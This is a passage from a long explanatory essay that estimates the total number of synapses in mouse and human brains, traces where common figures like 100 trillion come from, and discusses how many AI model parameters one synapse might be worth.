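This explains the odd rat entry in the online table. The table's 4.48 × 10¹¹ is close to IBM's 442 billion and is exactly 56 million times 8,000, so it looks like the same calculation with a slightly different neuron count. Because the figure covers only the cortex, dividing it by the 200 million neurons of the whole rat brain gives a misleadingly low number of synapses per neuron. The cat entry also seems to come from the IBM paper. It matches the size of the largest simulation in the paper's title, 10¹³ (10 trillion) synapses, and is well above the 6.1 trillion that the paper gives for a cat.

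The online table's figure of a trillion synapses for the mouse cannot have come from the mouse column of the IBM paper, where the figure is an eighth as large. The table's other references on mice are about counting neurons, so the trillion can't be traced to a measurement. Any account of its origin is a guess. Someone may have read IBM's table one or two columns too far to the right, where the SyNAPSE target is exactly 10¹², or multiplied a density of one synapse per µm³ by a brain volume of one cubic centimetre.

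The simplest guess is that someone multiplied 71 million neurons by a rule of thumb of about 10,000 synapses per neuron, which gives 7 × 10¹¹, and rounded to 10¹². But 10,000 is a figure for the large neurons of the cortex, and most neurons in the cerebellum have far fewer synapses. Leaving out the cerebellum gives 2.9 × 10¹¹, in line with the estimate of 300 billion above.

### The figure of a billion

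Some sources underestimate the mouse total. A page of the BRAIN Initiative, a research programme of the US National Institutes of Health, puts it at "around a billion synapses" and the human total at about 100 trillion. That would give a human 100,000 times as many synapses as a mouse, although a human has only 1,200 times as many neurons.

The MICrONS block alone rules out a total of one billion synapses for the mouse brain. It has 524 million detected synapses in 0.93 mm³, so at that density a billion would fill less than 2 mm³ of cortex. Spread over all 71 million neurons in the brain, a billion synapses would average 14 per neuron. If the true total is around 300 billion, the one-billion figure is too low by a factor of 300.

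The number may be a sample count that someone mistook for a total. In 2018, researchers reported imaging about a billion synapses in sections of mouse brain, using the fluorescent labels for PSD95 and SAP102. That result could be shortened to "a billion synapses in the mouse brain" and then misread as the total for a mouse. Alternatively, the writer may have meant a trillion and typed a billion. The page gives no source, so there is no way to tell which happened.

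### What a complete map would settle

A connectome is a map of every neuron in a piece of nervous tissue and of the synapses between them. Researchers have mapped most or all of the nervous system this way in two small animals. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,500 synapses, and the map of an adult fruit fly's brain published in 2024 contains about 139,000 neurons. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as that fly.

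A mouse connectome would replace the estimates in this section with a direct count, which would not require synapse densities, regional volumes or a conversion from fluorescent spots. Tissue shrinks during preparation, but this doesn't change the number of synapses. The connectome would also cover the 290 mm³ of "everything else", where most of the present uncertainty is.

Some error would remain because software would have to find the synapses, and the MICrONS network missed 11 percent of synapses even after training on the same kind of tissue. Abbott and colleagues list staining such a large piece of tissue evenly as one of the hurdles. If less of the stain reached the middle of the brain, the software would probably miss more synapses there.

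Synapse totals may also vary between mice. Abbott and colleagues expect every mouse connectome to be unique, and note that even genetically identical worms differ substantially in their wiring. Neuron totals in the mice that Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted differed by a factor of up to 1.6. If synapse totals vary as much, the first complete count, taken from one brain, could be well above or below the average for mice.

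Mapping a whole mouse brain is still mostly at the planning stage in 2026, and the MICrONS block covers only about a five-hundredth of the brain. Abbott and colleagues estimated in 2020 that a full map would need about a million terabytes of data and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, although later maps would be much cheaper once the equipment existed. They wanted to finish the imaging in years instead of decades. At the pace of the MICrONS project, finishing in five years would take about 250 microscopes.

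The largest cost comes after the imaging, when people have to find and repair the mistakes software makes in following thin axons from one image to the next. *Scaling up connectomics*, a report by the British research charity Wellcome on how to produce a mouse connectome, estimates that this proofreading might take around 100,000 person-years with existing technology, or nearly three working hours for every neuron in the brain. The report recommends a whole mouse connectome as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years, with a handful of centres doing the imaging and many more sharing the later stages. It also calls for investment to reduce the manual work, since nobody could pay for that many proofreaders.

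A reliable synapse total requires neither proofreading nor imaging the whole brain. Proofreading establishes which neuron each synapse belongs to, and counting synapses doesn't require knowing that. The MICrONS team got its total by detecting synapses automatically and checking 70 small pieces by hand. Anatomists could count the synapses in small blocks taken at random positions in every region, including the white matter and the layers of cell bodies that earlier studies avoided.

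In the hippocampus, the standard deviation of synapse density between blocks was 30 percent of the average, so 100 random blocks would be enough to estimate a region's average to within about 3 percent. Regions with more varied tissue would need more blocks, but a few thousand should be enough for the whole brain. This would be a large project for one laboratory, though much smaller than mapping a connectome, and it would reduce the uncertainty in the mouse total from a factor of two in either direction to perhaps 10 or 20 percent.

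## Estimating the total for a human, and where 100 trillion comes from

Most human synapse totals based on measurement trace back to five brains in Denmark. Tang, Nyengaard and colleagues (2001) estimated in *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* that the neocortex of five young men held 164 trillion synapses on average. Tang, Nyengaard and colleagues (2003) described the work brain by brain in *Stereology of Neuronal Connections* and rounded the average to 165 trillion. Both figures cover only the neocortex, and much of the confusion about human totals comes from people treating them as whole-brain counts.

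### Five brains

The men were 21.8 years old on average and had no record of neurological or psychiatric disease. Their brains went into fixative within two and a half days of death. The researchers picked one hemisphere of each brain at random, sliced it and laid a transparent grid of points over the cut faces. Each point stands for a known area, so multiplying the number of points that fall on cortex by that area and by the slice thickness gives the volume of the cortex. The volume averaged 590 cm³ for both hemispheres together.

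To measure synapse density, they took two blocks at random from each of four regions of the neocortex, eight per brain, and stained them to darken the synapses. They counted with disectors, using each pair of sections twice, first for synapses that appeared only in one section and then for those that appeared only in the other. The density also depends on section thickness, which they estimated from folds. Where a section folds over and stands upright, the narrowest fold is two sections wide, so half its width is the thickness. Overestimating the thickness by 10 percent would make the synapse total about 10 percent too low.

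The tissue shrank by 22 percent in volume during preparation, and the densities were corrected for this. Without the correction, the average total would have been about 212 trillion.

| Brain | Neocortex (cm³) | Synapses per µm³ | Synapses (trillions) | Synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 621 | 0.29 | 183 | 7,220 |
| 2 | 532 | 0.24 | 130 | 5,440 |
| 3 | 657 | 0.26 | 172 | 8,580 |
| 4 | 545 | 0.27 | 145 | 6,970 |
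| 5 | 594 | 0.32 | 193 | 6,510 |
| Average | 590 | 0.28 | 165 | 6,940 |

The researchers counted an average of only 288 synapses per brain, so each one represents more than half a trillion synapses in the estimated total. At the density they found, 288 synapses would be contained in about 800 µm³ of shrunken tissue, a cube about 9 µm on a side.

The totals are precise for such a small sample because the blocks came from random positions all over the cortex. Tang and colleagues put the chance error in one brain's total at about 14 percent. The five totals have a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) of 0.17, and the 2001 paper attributes 66 percent of the variance to imprecise measurement. The remaining 34 percent corresponds to a real difference between the men of about 10 percent, since 0.17 × √0.34 is 0.10. The figures for single regions are much noisier.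 In the occipital cortex, at the back of the head, the densities ran from 0.16 to 0.61 per µm³, probably more because each brain had only two blocks there than because the men differed.

With five brains, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average runs from about 132 to 197 trillion, which covers only chance errors. The team tested for one possible systematic error, decay between death and fixation, in a dog, a cow and three pigs kept under conditions like those of a human corpse. After a two-day delay, synaptic density was 3.9 percent lower, which was not a statistically significant difference. A sample of five animals is too small to rule out a somewhat larger loss, but if the loss in the human brains was 3.9 percent, the total would rise only from 164 to 171 trillion.

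Unrecognised synapses could matter more. According to Tang and colleagues, more than 20 percent of synapses leave traces too small or too flatly cut for an anatomist to recognise reliably in a single section. A second section probably reveals only some of them, so the true total could be well above 165 trillion.

### How a figure for the cortex became a figure for the brain

Two years after the first paper, members of the same group put the neocortex at about 0.15 quadrillion synapses, or 150 trillion, in *Aging and the human neocortex* (Pakkenberg, Pelvig and colleagues, 2003). This round figure may be older than the published five-brain average rather than a rounding of it. *Number of synapses in cortex*, an entry in the BioNumbers database of biological quantities, also lists a Danish article from 1997 as a source for the figure.

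The neurologist David Drachman then brought it to a wider audience in a 2005 article in *Neurology*, *Do we have brain to spare?* In the passage quoted in BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex*, he gives about 20 billion neocortical neurons, an average of 7,000 synaptic connections each, and a total of 0.15 quadrillion (150 trillion). The 7,000 is almost certainly the Danish group's 6,940, rounded. Multiplying Drachman's two numbers gives 140 trillion, which is close to his total.

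He added that this amounts to "about a trillion synapses per cubic centimeter of cortex", which can't be right. At that density, 150 trillion synapses would occupy 150 cm³, about a quarter of the 590 cm³ that Tang and colleagues measured for the cortex. Dividing 150 trillion by 590 cm³ gives about 0.25 trillion per cubic centimetre. Dividing by the volume of the whole brain, about 1.5 litres, gives 0.1 trillion, so using the wrong volume doesn't explain the error. Multiplying the quoted density by the measured volume of the cortex gives 590 trillion synapses instead of 150 trillion.

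A more common mistake was to apply the 7,000 to every neuron in the brain. *Scale of the Human Brain*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, traces this to a Wikipedia article. In April 2015, the article gave each of the brain's 100 billion neurons an average of 7,000 connections and cited Drachman, who had written only about neocortical neurons. That makes 700 trillion connections in total, which contradicts the 100 to 500 trillion that the same passage gave for an adult.

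*600 trillion synapses and Alzheimers disease* (2018), a post by the Jackson Laboratory, a US genetics institute, repeats the step. Its total of 600 trillion is about 7,000 synapses per neuron times 86 billion neurons, rather than 100 billion.

Most of the error from assuming 7,000 synapses for every neuron comes from the cerebellum. Its 69 billion neurons would have 483 trillion synapses at that rate. But nearly all of those neurons are granule cells, which at five inputs each have about a third of a trillion synapses.

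The popular online table of animals ranked by neurons instead underestimates the human total. Its figure of 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses is for the neocortex alone, relabeled as a total for the whole brain, so it omits the synapses in the cerebellum, the brainstem and the structures deep inside the brain.

The storage estimate in *On human nanoscale synaptome* multiplies neurons by synapses per neuron, then halves the product because two neurons share each synapse and would otherwise both count it. That is correct if "synapses per neuron" includes both the synapses a neuron receives and those it makes. But Tang and colleagues got the figure of 7,000 synapses per neuron by dividing a total that counted each synapse once by the number of neurons, so halving it would wrongly leave out half the synapses.

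### Where 100 trillion comes from

None of these steps produces 100 trillion. In *Neuroscience at Scale*, a post on a blog of the scientific publisher PLOS, Rose explains the figure as 100 billion neurons times 1,000 connections each, and says it appears in popular articles and teaching tools but seldom in peer-reviewed journals. For example, *Part 1* of a guide to Alzheimer's disease by the US National Institute on Aging lists "about" 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses with no derivation.

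Both factors are doubtful. The estimate of 100 billion neurons has since fallen to 86 billion, and the figure of 1,000 synapses per neuron does not seem to come from a measurement. AI Impacts gives an average of around 1,000, but gets it by dividing the usual synapse total by the usual neuron count, so multiplying it by 100 billion neurons is not an independent check on the total.

The other likely origin is rounding, since 10¹⁴ is the power of ten nearest to 150 or 164 trillion. AI Impacts suspects that people who quote 10¹⁴ are assuming that the neocortex holds the great majority of the brain's synapses. 10¹⁴ is fine as an order of magnitude, but it is misleading when someone writes it out as "100 trillion" and readers take it for a measurement.

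Textbook estimates also differ. The neuroscientist Eric Chudler's collection of brain facts, which AI Impacts cites, lists 60 trillion synapses for the cerebral cortex from a 1998 book by Shepherd and 240 trillion from a 1999 book by Koch. Shepherd assumed 10 billion cortical neurons and Koch 20 billion, which implies 6,000 and 12,000 synapses per neuron. The 100 trillion figure falls between the two totals, which may have helped keep it in use.

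Some scientists have given higher figures. The Stanford physiologist Stephen Smith said in *New imaging method developed at Stanford reveals stunning details of brain connections* (Goldman, 2010) that the cerebral cortex alone has more than 125 trillion synapses. The article also reports about 200 billion neurons in the brain, more than twice the current figure, so its numbers call for some caution.

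The review *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* also gives a figure of about 100 trillion for the human cortex, but for spines, the tiny knobs on dendrites where most excitatory synapses sit. In the entorhinal tissue described in *Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics*, about 61 percent of synapses were on spines, and nearly all spines had just one synapse. If the same share held across the cortex, 100 trillion spines would mean about 165 trillion synapses. That is suspiciously close to the Danish count, and the spine figure may itself be a round number not based on a count.

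### Adding the rest of the brain

AI Impacts knew of no convincing estimate of synaptic density outside the cortex, so it extrapolated from the neocortex by volume and by energy use. The neocortex makes up about 80 percent of the brain's volume (1,006.5 of 1,251.8 cm³), so the whole brain would have about 1.3 times the neocortical total. The neocortex uses 44 percent of the brain's energy, which gives a factor of about 2.3. Drachman's neuron count times his synapses per neuron gives 140 trillion synapses in the neocortex, and multiplying that by the two factors gives 180 to 320 trillion for the whole brain.

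The 80 percent must include the white matter under the cortex, since Tang and colleagues measured only 590 cm³ of cortex. They also found an average of 475 cm³ of white matter in a separate group of five women aged 18 to 57, and the two volumes add up to roughly the one AI Impacts used. The calculation therefore assumes that the rest of the brain has the same synapse density as cortex and white matter combined, about 0.14 synapses per µm³ if the total is 140 trillion. This assumption is crude but not absurd, because the rest of the brain also contains both gray and white matter.

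The energy version implies an implausibly high synapse density outside the neocortex. If the neocortex has 140 trillion synapses and the whole brain has 320 trillion, the other 180 trillion have to fit into the remaining 245 cm³. That is 0.73 per µm³, more than two and a half times the density Tang and colleagues found in the neocortex. In mice, the neocortex has one of the highest synapse densities in the brain, and there is no obvious reason for the human brain to differ. Neurons also use energy to send pulses down their axons and to stay ready to fire, so energy use is a poor measure of synapse numbers.

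An estimate for the cerebellum makes the upper end look less plausible. The cerebellum is about a tenth of the brain, or 125 cm³. Its most heavily connected neurons, the Purkinje cells, have up to 200,000 synapses each. A human has very roughly 30 million of them, which gives 6 trillion synapses if every cell has the maximum. That is a high estimate for the Purkinje cells, but it leaves out the synapses on the cerebellum's smaller neurons.

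Estimating from density gives a similar answer. In the fluorescence data for mice, the cerebellar cortex has about a third as many synapses per µm³ as the neocortex. Multiplying a third of 0.28 synapses per µm³ by 125 cm³ gives about 12 trillion synapses.

Even a deliberately extreme assumption about the cerebellum gives a total below 320 trillion synapses. If the entire human cerebellum, including its white matter, were as dense as the layer that anatomists counted in the rat, at 0.8 synapses per µm³, it would hold 100 trillion. The remaining 120 cm³ of brain would add 34 trillion at the density of the neocortex. With 165 trillion for the neocortex, the total is 299 trillion.

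More realistic estimates are 6 to 12 trillion synapses for the cerebellum and 11 to 34 trillion for everything else outside the neocortex, where the 11 trillion assumes a third of neocortical density. Adding these to the neocortex's 165 trillion gives about 180 to 210 trillion for the whole brain. This supports the lower end of the AI Impacts range, and the main uncertainty is in the neocortical count.

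### Newer counts in human tissue

Most of the newer human counts give much higher synapse densities than the Danish one. The entorhinal study, published in 2025, reports an average of 0.41 synapses per µm³ over all layers, although dividing its total count by its total volume gives 0.45. It also lists densities between 0.44 and 0.76 for other parts of the human cortex, measured with the same technique.

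*Corpora amylacea and synaptic organization in the human brain* (2026) reports the highest recent figures, 0.58 to 0.77 synapses per µm³ in the third layer of the temporal cortex. They come from five patients who had surgery for epilepsy and whose tissue was free of corpora amylacea. An earlier count in the same layer and area, cited in the entorhinal study, was 0.49 per µm³.

*Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* describes a simulation that also assumes a higher density, 0.66 synapses per µm³ everywhere in the cortex, which is more than twice the Danish average.

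The cubic millimetre of temporal cortex that Shapson-Coe and colleagues reconstructed has a lower synapse density, even after correction for missed synapses. Multiplying each density by 590 cm³ gives widely varying totals for the neocortex. For densities that refer to neuropil, the totals in the table are based on the assumption that neuropil fills 90 percent of the cortex, in line with the 86 to 96 percent in the entorhinal tissue.

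| Basis | Synapses per µm³ | Neocortex total (trillions) |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, by volume | 0.14–0.16 | 83–94 |
| Cubic millimetre of temporal cortex, by neurons | – | 112–162 |
| Tang and colleagues, whole neocortex | 0.28 | 165 |
| Entorhinal cortex, neuropil | 0.41 | 218 |
| Cortex model | 0.66 | 389 |
| Temporal cortex of epilepsy patients, neuropil | 0.58–0.77 | 308–409 |

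The second row multiplies synapses per neuron by the number of neurons, so it doesn't need a volume. The cubic millimetre contains 9,300 detected synapses per neuron, or about 10,100 after correcting for those the software missed. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, a review, gives 12 to 16 billion neurons for the human cortex. The product is 112 to 162 trillion synapses.

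The two rows from the same sample disagree because its neurons are unusually sparse. The sample has about 15,300 neurons per cubic millimetre, and a 590 cm³ neocortex at that density would have only 9 billion neurons. Some of the sample is white matter, and some areas of cortex have fewer cells than others. The sample's neuron density is probably too low to represent the whole neocortex, so the row based on neurons is more reliable.

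That row also fits the Danish count better than the published ratios suggest. Tang and colleagues got 6,940 synapses per neuron because they used high neuron counts from an earlier study. Their ratios for the five brains imply between 20 and 30 billion neurons each. With 16 billion neurons, their 165 trillion synapses would come to 10,300 per neuron, almost exactly the figure from the corrected cubic millimetre. The two methods are very different, but their agreement depends on assuming 16 billion neurons, and published averages for the human cortex run from 10 to 21 billion.

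Several of the highest densities in the table come from the third layer alone and may be too high for the cortex as a whole. In the entorhinal cortex, for example, the deep layers had about 0.35 synapses per µm³, compared with 0.47 at the surface. Tang and colleagues similarly criticise anatomists for sampling the "ideal" piece of tissue. However, volume electron microscopy should miss fewer synapses than a pair of thin sections does.

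The 2025 authors compare their densities with those from an older thin-section study of the human entorhinal cortex, which found 0.32 and 0.27 synapses per µm³ in two layers. These are about 30 percent lower than the 2025 densities and close to the Danish average. The gap has several possible causes, since the older study had older subjects, a longer delay before fixation, and density estimates from single sections. If thin sections do miss about 30 percent of synapses, the neocortical total becomes 165 ÷ 0.7, or 236 trillion, which is close to the entorhinal row of the table.

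### Age and differences between people

Goldman describes bursts of synapse growth in fetal development, infancy and adolescence, each followed by heavy pruning, and then a slow decline with age. The common claim that a three-year-old has a quadrillion synapses, repeated in both the Wikipedia article and the Jackson Laboratory post, looks too high. It is about five times a plausible adult total. Fitting that many synapses into an adult-sized neocortex would require 1.7 per µm³, while the highest human density in the entorhinal study's comparison is 0.99, in a thin layer of the hippocampus. Young children may well have many more synapses than adults, but the quadrillion figure looks like the result of rounding up inflated adult figures.

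Evidence on old age is limited. Pakkenberg and colleagues found that neocortical neuron numbers differ by less than 10 percent between the ages of 20 and 90, and BioNumbers' *Average decrease in number of cortical neurons from age 20 to 90* quotes Drachman's figure of 9.5 percent. Connections may decline more than neurons. Tang and colleagues measured the total length of the insulated axons in the white matter of ten women and found 27 percent less in a group with an average age of 74 (86,000 km) than in a group with an average age of 38 (118,000 km). If synapses fell by as much, the neocortical total would drop from 165 to about 120 trillion. This estimate is unreliable because axons in the white matter are only the long-distance part of the wiring.

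Pakkenberg and colleagues also report that sex affects the structures they measured more than age does. All five brains in the synapse count came from young men, so the average over adults of both sexes and all ages is probably lower, perhaps by 10 or 20 percent.

Differences between individuals are of a similar size. Among the three people in the entorhinal study, the coefficient of variation for density within a given layer was 1 to 12 percent. Average density varied by about 12 percent among the five epilepsy patients, and neocortex volume varied by 9 percent among the Danish brains. Disease can have a larger effect, as the patients with deposits had roughly half as many synapses per µm³ as the others. For healthy adults, though, the estimated total depends much more on the counting method than on the person.

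### A defensible range

A reasonable estimate for a healthy adult brain is about 200 trillion synapses, though the true number could be half or twice that. This estimate takes the only count that sampled the whole neocortex at random and adds 20 to 45 trillion for the rest of the brain. Correcting for unrecognised synapses would raise it, and correcting for a sample made up only of young men would lower it, so there is little reason to adjust it either way.

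The total would be as low as 100 trillion only if the sparse cubic millimetre were typical of the entire neocortex, and as high as 400 trillion only if most of the cortex were nearly as dense as the densest small blocks of neuropil. Both are possible but unlikely. Totals of 600 or 700 trillion come from a multiplication error, so the range excludes them.

The usual figure of 100 trillion is therefore at the low end of what anatomists can defend, even before any adjustment for how many synapses are "effective". Using it instead of 200 trillion is an error of 0.3 orders of magnitude, or about seven months of growth if the largest models grew tenfold every two years. The 200 trillion total also fits the mouse much better. Outside the cerebellum, it works out to about 12,000 synapses per neuron in humans, compared with about 10,000 in mice if the mouse total is 300 billion.

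## How many parameters one synapse is worth

Parameter parity assumes that one synapse is worth one parameter, so a brain with 200 trillion synapses matches a model with 200 trillion parameters. If a synapse were worth 0.1 parameters, the matching model would need 20 trillion, and if it were worth 10, the model would need 2 quadrillion. Nobody has measured this exchange rate, and one is popular mainly because it is simple. *Parameter vs Synapse?*, a question on an online forum, calls the rate the biggest issue missing from discussions of AI timelines and considers values both above and below one plausible.

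A parameter is one number that works the same way every time. A synapse would be worth less than one parameter if its strength were coarse or unreliable, if it duplicated another synapse, or if learning never changed it. It would be worth more than one if it held several learned numbers, or if the dendrite around it did calculations that an artificial network needs extra parameters to do.

### How much information a synapse can store

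Something that can take one of N equally likely values stores log₂ N bits, so a dial with 16 equally likely positions stores 4 bits. The strength of a synapse varies continuously, so its number of distinguishable values depends on how precisely learning sets it. If two synapses with identical histories could differ in strength by 50 percent, we could infer almost nothing about the histories of two others from a 20 percent difference between them.

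Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, estimated this precision from pairs of synapses that an axon sometimes forms on the same dendrite. The two synapses receive the same pulses and sit close together, so learning should set them to the same strength. Any difference between them shows how imprecise the process is.

They searched for pairs of spines that shared both an axon and a dendrite in hippocampal tissue from three male rats, including a 6 × 6 × 5 µm block in which they had reconstructed every axon and dendrite. They estimated synapse strength from the volume of the spine head, the bulb at the spine's tip, because the two are closely correlated. They excluded one unusual case in which a single axon swelling served three spines. The other 17 pairs had a median coefficient of variation in head volume of 0.083.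 For 127 pairs of spines that shared an axon but sat on different dendrites, the figure was 0.39, and those spines were no more alike than random pairs.

The largest spine head had 60 times the volume of the smallest. To find how many distinct sizes fit into that range, Bartol and colleagues spaced neighbouring sizes so that an ideal observer would assign a spine to the right one 69 percent of the time, a common threshold in research on perception. That threshold corresponds to a constant of 1.015, and the spacing is

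ratio between neighbouring sizes = 1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015 = 1.17

The largest size is about 60 times the smallest, so covering the range in steps of 17 percent takes log 60 ÷ log 1.17, or about 26 steps, which is equivalent to log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76 percent gives 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits.

Bartol and colleagues present 4.7 bits as a minimum, since errors in tracing the spines make the pairs look less alike than they are. But the figure may also be too high, because a synapse with 26 sizes stores log₂ 26 bits only if each size can always be told apart from the next, and the 69 percent threshold allows a mistake almost a third of the time. If sizes were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with normally distributed scatter of 8.3 percent, the size of a spine would carry roughly 3.6 bits of information about its history.

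The same group later revised its method. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, sorted the 288 spine heads in the fully reconstructed block by size and divided them into bins. Setting each bin's width to the median difference within a pair, which was 0.12 for the 10 pairs in that block, gave 24 bins. Spines spread evenly over these bins would store 4.59 bits each, but the actual, uneven spread gave 4.1.

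The new method is much less sensitive to extreme values. Adding one unusually large spine from an older study raises the number of sizes from 26 to 39 under the 2015 method, but only from 24 to 25 under the new one. The new method still counts some scatter as information. By definition, half of the pairs differ by more than the median, so the two members of each of those pairs would land in different bins despite having the same history.

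Other estimates are lower. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* finds 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine across mammalian brains, or 4 to 10 distinguishable states. It gives 2.7 to 2.8 bits for the rat hippocampus and attributes the difference from the higher published figures to the estimation method.

Evidence from mouse visual cortex suggests an even lower value. According to *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, the size of a synapse between two neurons in the upper layers is well described as the sum of a two-valued part and a continuous part. When two synapses joined the same two cells, their two-valued parts usually matched, but their continuous parts did not. Spontaneous fluctuations may account for most of the continuous part. If so, activity sets these synapses to one of two states, and each stores at most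 1 bit.

That result is hard to reconcile with 26 sizes, but the two studies compared slightly different things. Synapses between the same two cells can sit on different branches of the receiving neuron, where local activity may differ, and Bartol and colleagues say their block of tissue was too small to test whether such synapses converge in size. The hippocampus may also set its synapses more precisely than the visual cortex. Capacity also seems to change with experience. *Temporal dynamics of learning-promoted synaptic diversity in CA1 pyramidal neurons* cites evidence that long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses after intense activity, raises it in another part of the hippocampus.

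*Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses* (Barrett and van Rossum, 2008) calculates how much a neuron can store when its synapses have a limited number of strengths and new memories overwrite old ones. Below a critical number of synapses per neuron, comparable to the numbers in real brains, these synapses store about as much as synapses with continuous, unbounded strengths. An estimate that counts a synapse for less because it has few possible strengths may therefore be too low.

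All of these figures are capacities, and they don't show how much information synapses actually store. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) reported that no framework existed for measuring the information in a network's connections, and proposed one for a simple type of memory network.

### Noisy, duplicate and unlearned synapses

Even if a synapse's average strength is precise, single signals through it are not. In the hippocampus, a signal typically activates the next neuron only 10 to 20 percent of the time, according to PsyPost's *Memory capacity of brain is 10 times more than previously thought* (2016), a reprinted press release about the Bartol study. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many pulses it takes to average out this unreliability. If each pulse releases neurotransmitter with probability *p*, the number needed to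 match the precision of the pairs is

n = (1 − p) ÷ (p × 0.083²)

This comes to about 1,300 pulses when *p* is 0.1 and 145 when it is 0.5. At one pulse per second, 1,300 pulses would take 22 minutes. A brain that has to react within a second can't read a synapse to anything like 4.7 bits, although the neuron adds up many synapses at once, which cancels some of the noise. Bartol and colleagues also suggest that unreliability could be useful, because it may save energy and it resembles dropout, a training technique that leaves out random parts of an artificial network at each step to keep it from fitting its examples too closely.

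Counting synapses also counts some connections more than once. In an artificial network, one weight usually joins each pair of connected units, but two neurons often share several synapses. Pairs of neurons in layer 5 of the cortex can share four to eight. On the extreme assumption that every connection in the brain consists of six synapses, 150 trillion synapses would make only 25 trillion connections, or about 0.17 parameters per synapse. In the hippocampus, double synapses are at about 10 percent, according to the press release, which would lower the number of connections by less than a tenth.

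Several synapses between the same two cells can be several useful parameters. Beniaguev's doctoral thesis, *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023), describes a simple model neuron that receives several synapses from each axon, placed at different points on the dendrite. Signals from far out on a dendrite arrive later and more spread out in time than signals from close by, so adjusting the synapses separately changes how the neuron responds to the timing of its inputs. With these extra synapses, the model neuron could learn to fire at precise moments in response to particular patterns.

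Some synapses probably store nothing learned. Genes and early development set up much of the wiring behind breathing, reflexes and other inborn behaviour, and some of the variation between synapses may be spontaneous drift. Learning may also use synapses inefficiently. A neuron can adjust its synapses only with signals that reach it, while backpropagation, the standard method for training AI models, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the final error. But an AI model's weights start out random, and training may add little useful content to many of them. Wasted synapses reduce the number of parameters one synapse is worth only if the brain wastes a larger share of its synapses than the model wastes of its parameters, and nobody has good figures for either share.

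### Synapses with more than one number

A synapse's response to a pulse depends on its recent activity as well as its average strength. Several pulses in quick succession can temporarily strengthen or weaken the response, to a degree that varies between synapses. Samavat and colleagues count this short-term change as part of synaptic strength, alongside quantities like those in Katz's definition. They expect chemical and structural changes on other timescales to add to the capacity they measured.

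These variables increase the number of parameters a synapse is worth only if learning sets them separately at each synapse. A time constant shared by all synapses of one type is a single parameter for billions of synapses, like the fixed function in an artificial neuron. Variables that always rise and fall together count only once, and Bartol and colleagues found that spine head size, synapse area and the number of sacs near the membrane are strongly correlated.

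One of their measurements suggests that a synapse stores a second number. The neck of a spine, the thin stalk joining its head to the dendrite, had almost the same diameter in both members of a pair, yet neck diameter was only weakly related to head size across all spines. A synapse's history therefore seems to control at least two dimensions of its shape. If the neck affects how the synapse works and stores as many distinguishable values as the head, one synapse could be worth twice as many parameters. This evidence is weak because it comes from so few pairs.

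### Dendrites that compute

An artificial neuron adds up weighted inputs, but dendrites do more than that. Some excitatory synapses have NMDA receptors, which pass current only if the surrounding dendrite is already active, so the effect of one synapse depends on its neighbours' activity. If a single neuron behaves like a small network, counting only its synapses could understate what the brain can compute.

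Beniaguev's thesis includes a study of this question that he published in 2021 with Idan Segev and Michael London. They started from a detailed simulation of one large neuron from layer 5 of the rat's touch cortex, including the shape of its dendrites and the behaviour of its channels and receptors. They fed it random input pulses for more than 200 hours of simulated time, then trained artificial networks of different sizes to predict its output to the millisecond from the input alone.

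A single hidden unit could easily copy a simple model neuron, which adds up inputs that fade over time and fires at a threshold. Copying the detailed neuron took a network with seven hidden layers of 128 channels each, which used the previous 153 milliseconds of input. This network predicted pulses with an AUC of 0.9911. AUC is the probability that the network rates a random millisecond with a pulse higher than a random one without, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The network also explained 94.6 percent of the variation in the neuron's voltage.

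With the NMDA receptors removed from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units reached an AUC of 0.9913, so most of the extra depth came from those receptors and their interaction with the branching dendrites. The team trained 137 networks in all, and those modeling the neuron with NMDA receptors needed five to eight layers to pass an AUC threshold of 0.9910.

*Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* reports that the seven-layer network has 9.2 million trainable parameters, based on the network's source code. Dividing by the simulated neuron's 1,278 inputs gives a naive estimate of 7,200 parameters per synapse. With 200 trillion synapses, that would put the human reference point above 10¹⁸ parameters.

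There are two reasons not to use this figure. First, the parameter count depends heavily on how the network represents time. *Parallel functional architectures* describes a similar network with fewer layers that needed 31 million parameters, mainly because it tracked time in steps of 0.2 milliseconds instead of 1 millisecond. Second, Beniaguev and his co-authors call their result an upper bound, because they tried only two types of network and a smaller network might do as well.

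A smaller one did. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, designed an artificial neuron with an internal memory that fades over time, then trained it on the same simulation data. It passed the same accuracy threshold with about 53,000 parameters, and a version that first summed its inputs by branch needed only about 8,000. That is 41 and 6 parameters per input:

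| Network copying the simulated neuron | Parameters | Parameters per input |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network (2021) | 9.2 million | 7,200 |
| Standard memory network (LSTM) | 266,000 | 210 |
| Leaky memory neuron | 53,000 | 41 |
| Leaky memory neuron with branches | 8,000 | 6 |

Better design thus cut the apparent number of parameters per synapse by a factor of more than a thousand in two years, and further work could lower it again. The number would probably also be lower for a neuron with more inputs. If a neuron with 10,000 synapses needed the same 7,000 or so parameters for its dendrites, they would add only 0.7 per synapse. A larger dendrite may need more parameters, but not necessarily in proportion to its number of synapses.

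The animal also does not learn most of these parameters. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that changes in synapses correspond mainly to changes in the input layer of their network, while the deeper layers represent the fixed physics of the cell. A model could store those deeper layers once for each type of neuron and reuse them for billions of cells. This would require more arithmetic for each signal but add few parameters. Learning that changes the properties of whole branches, which happens in some neurons, would be an exception.

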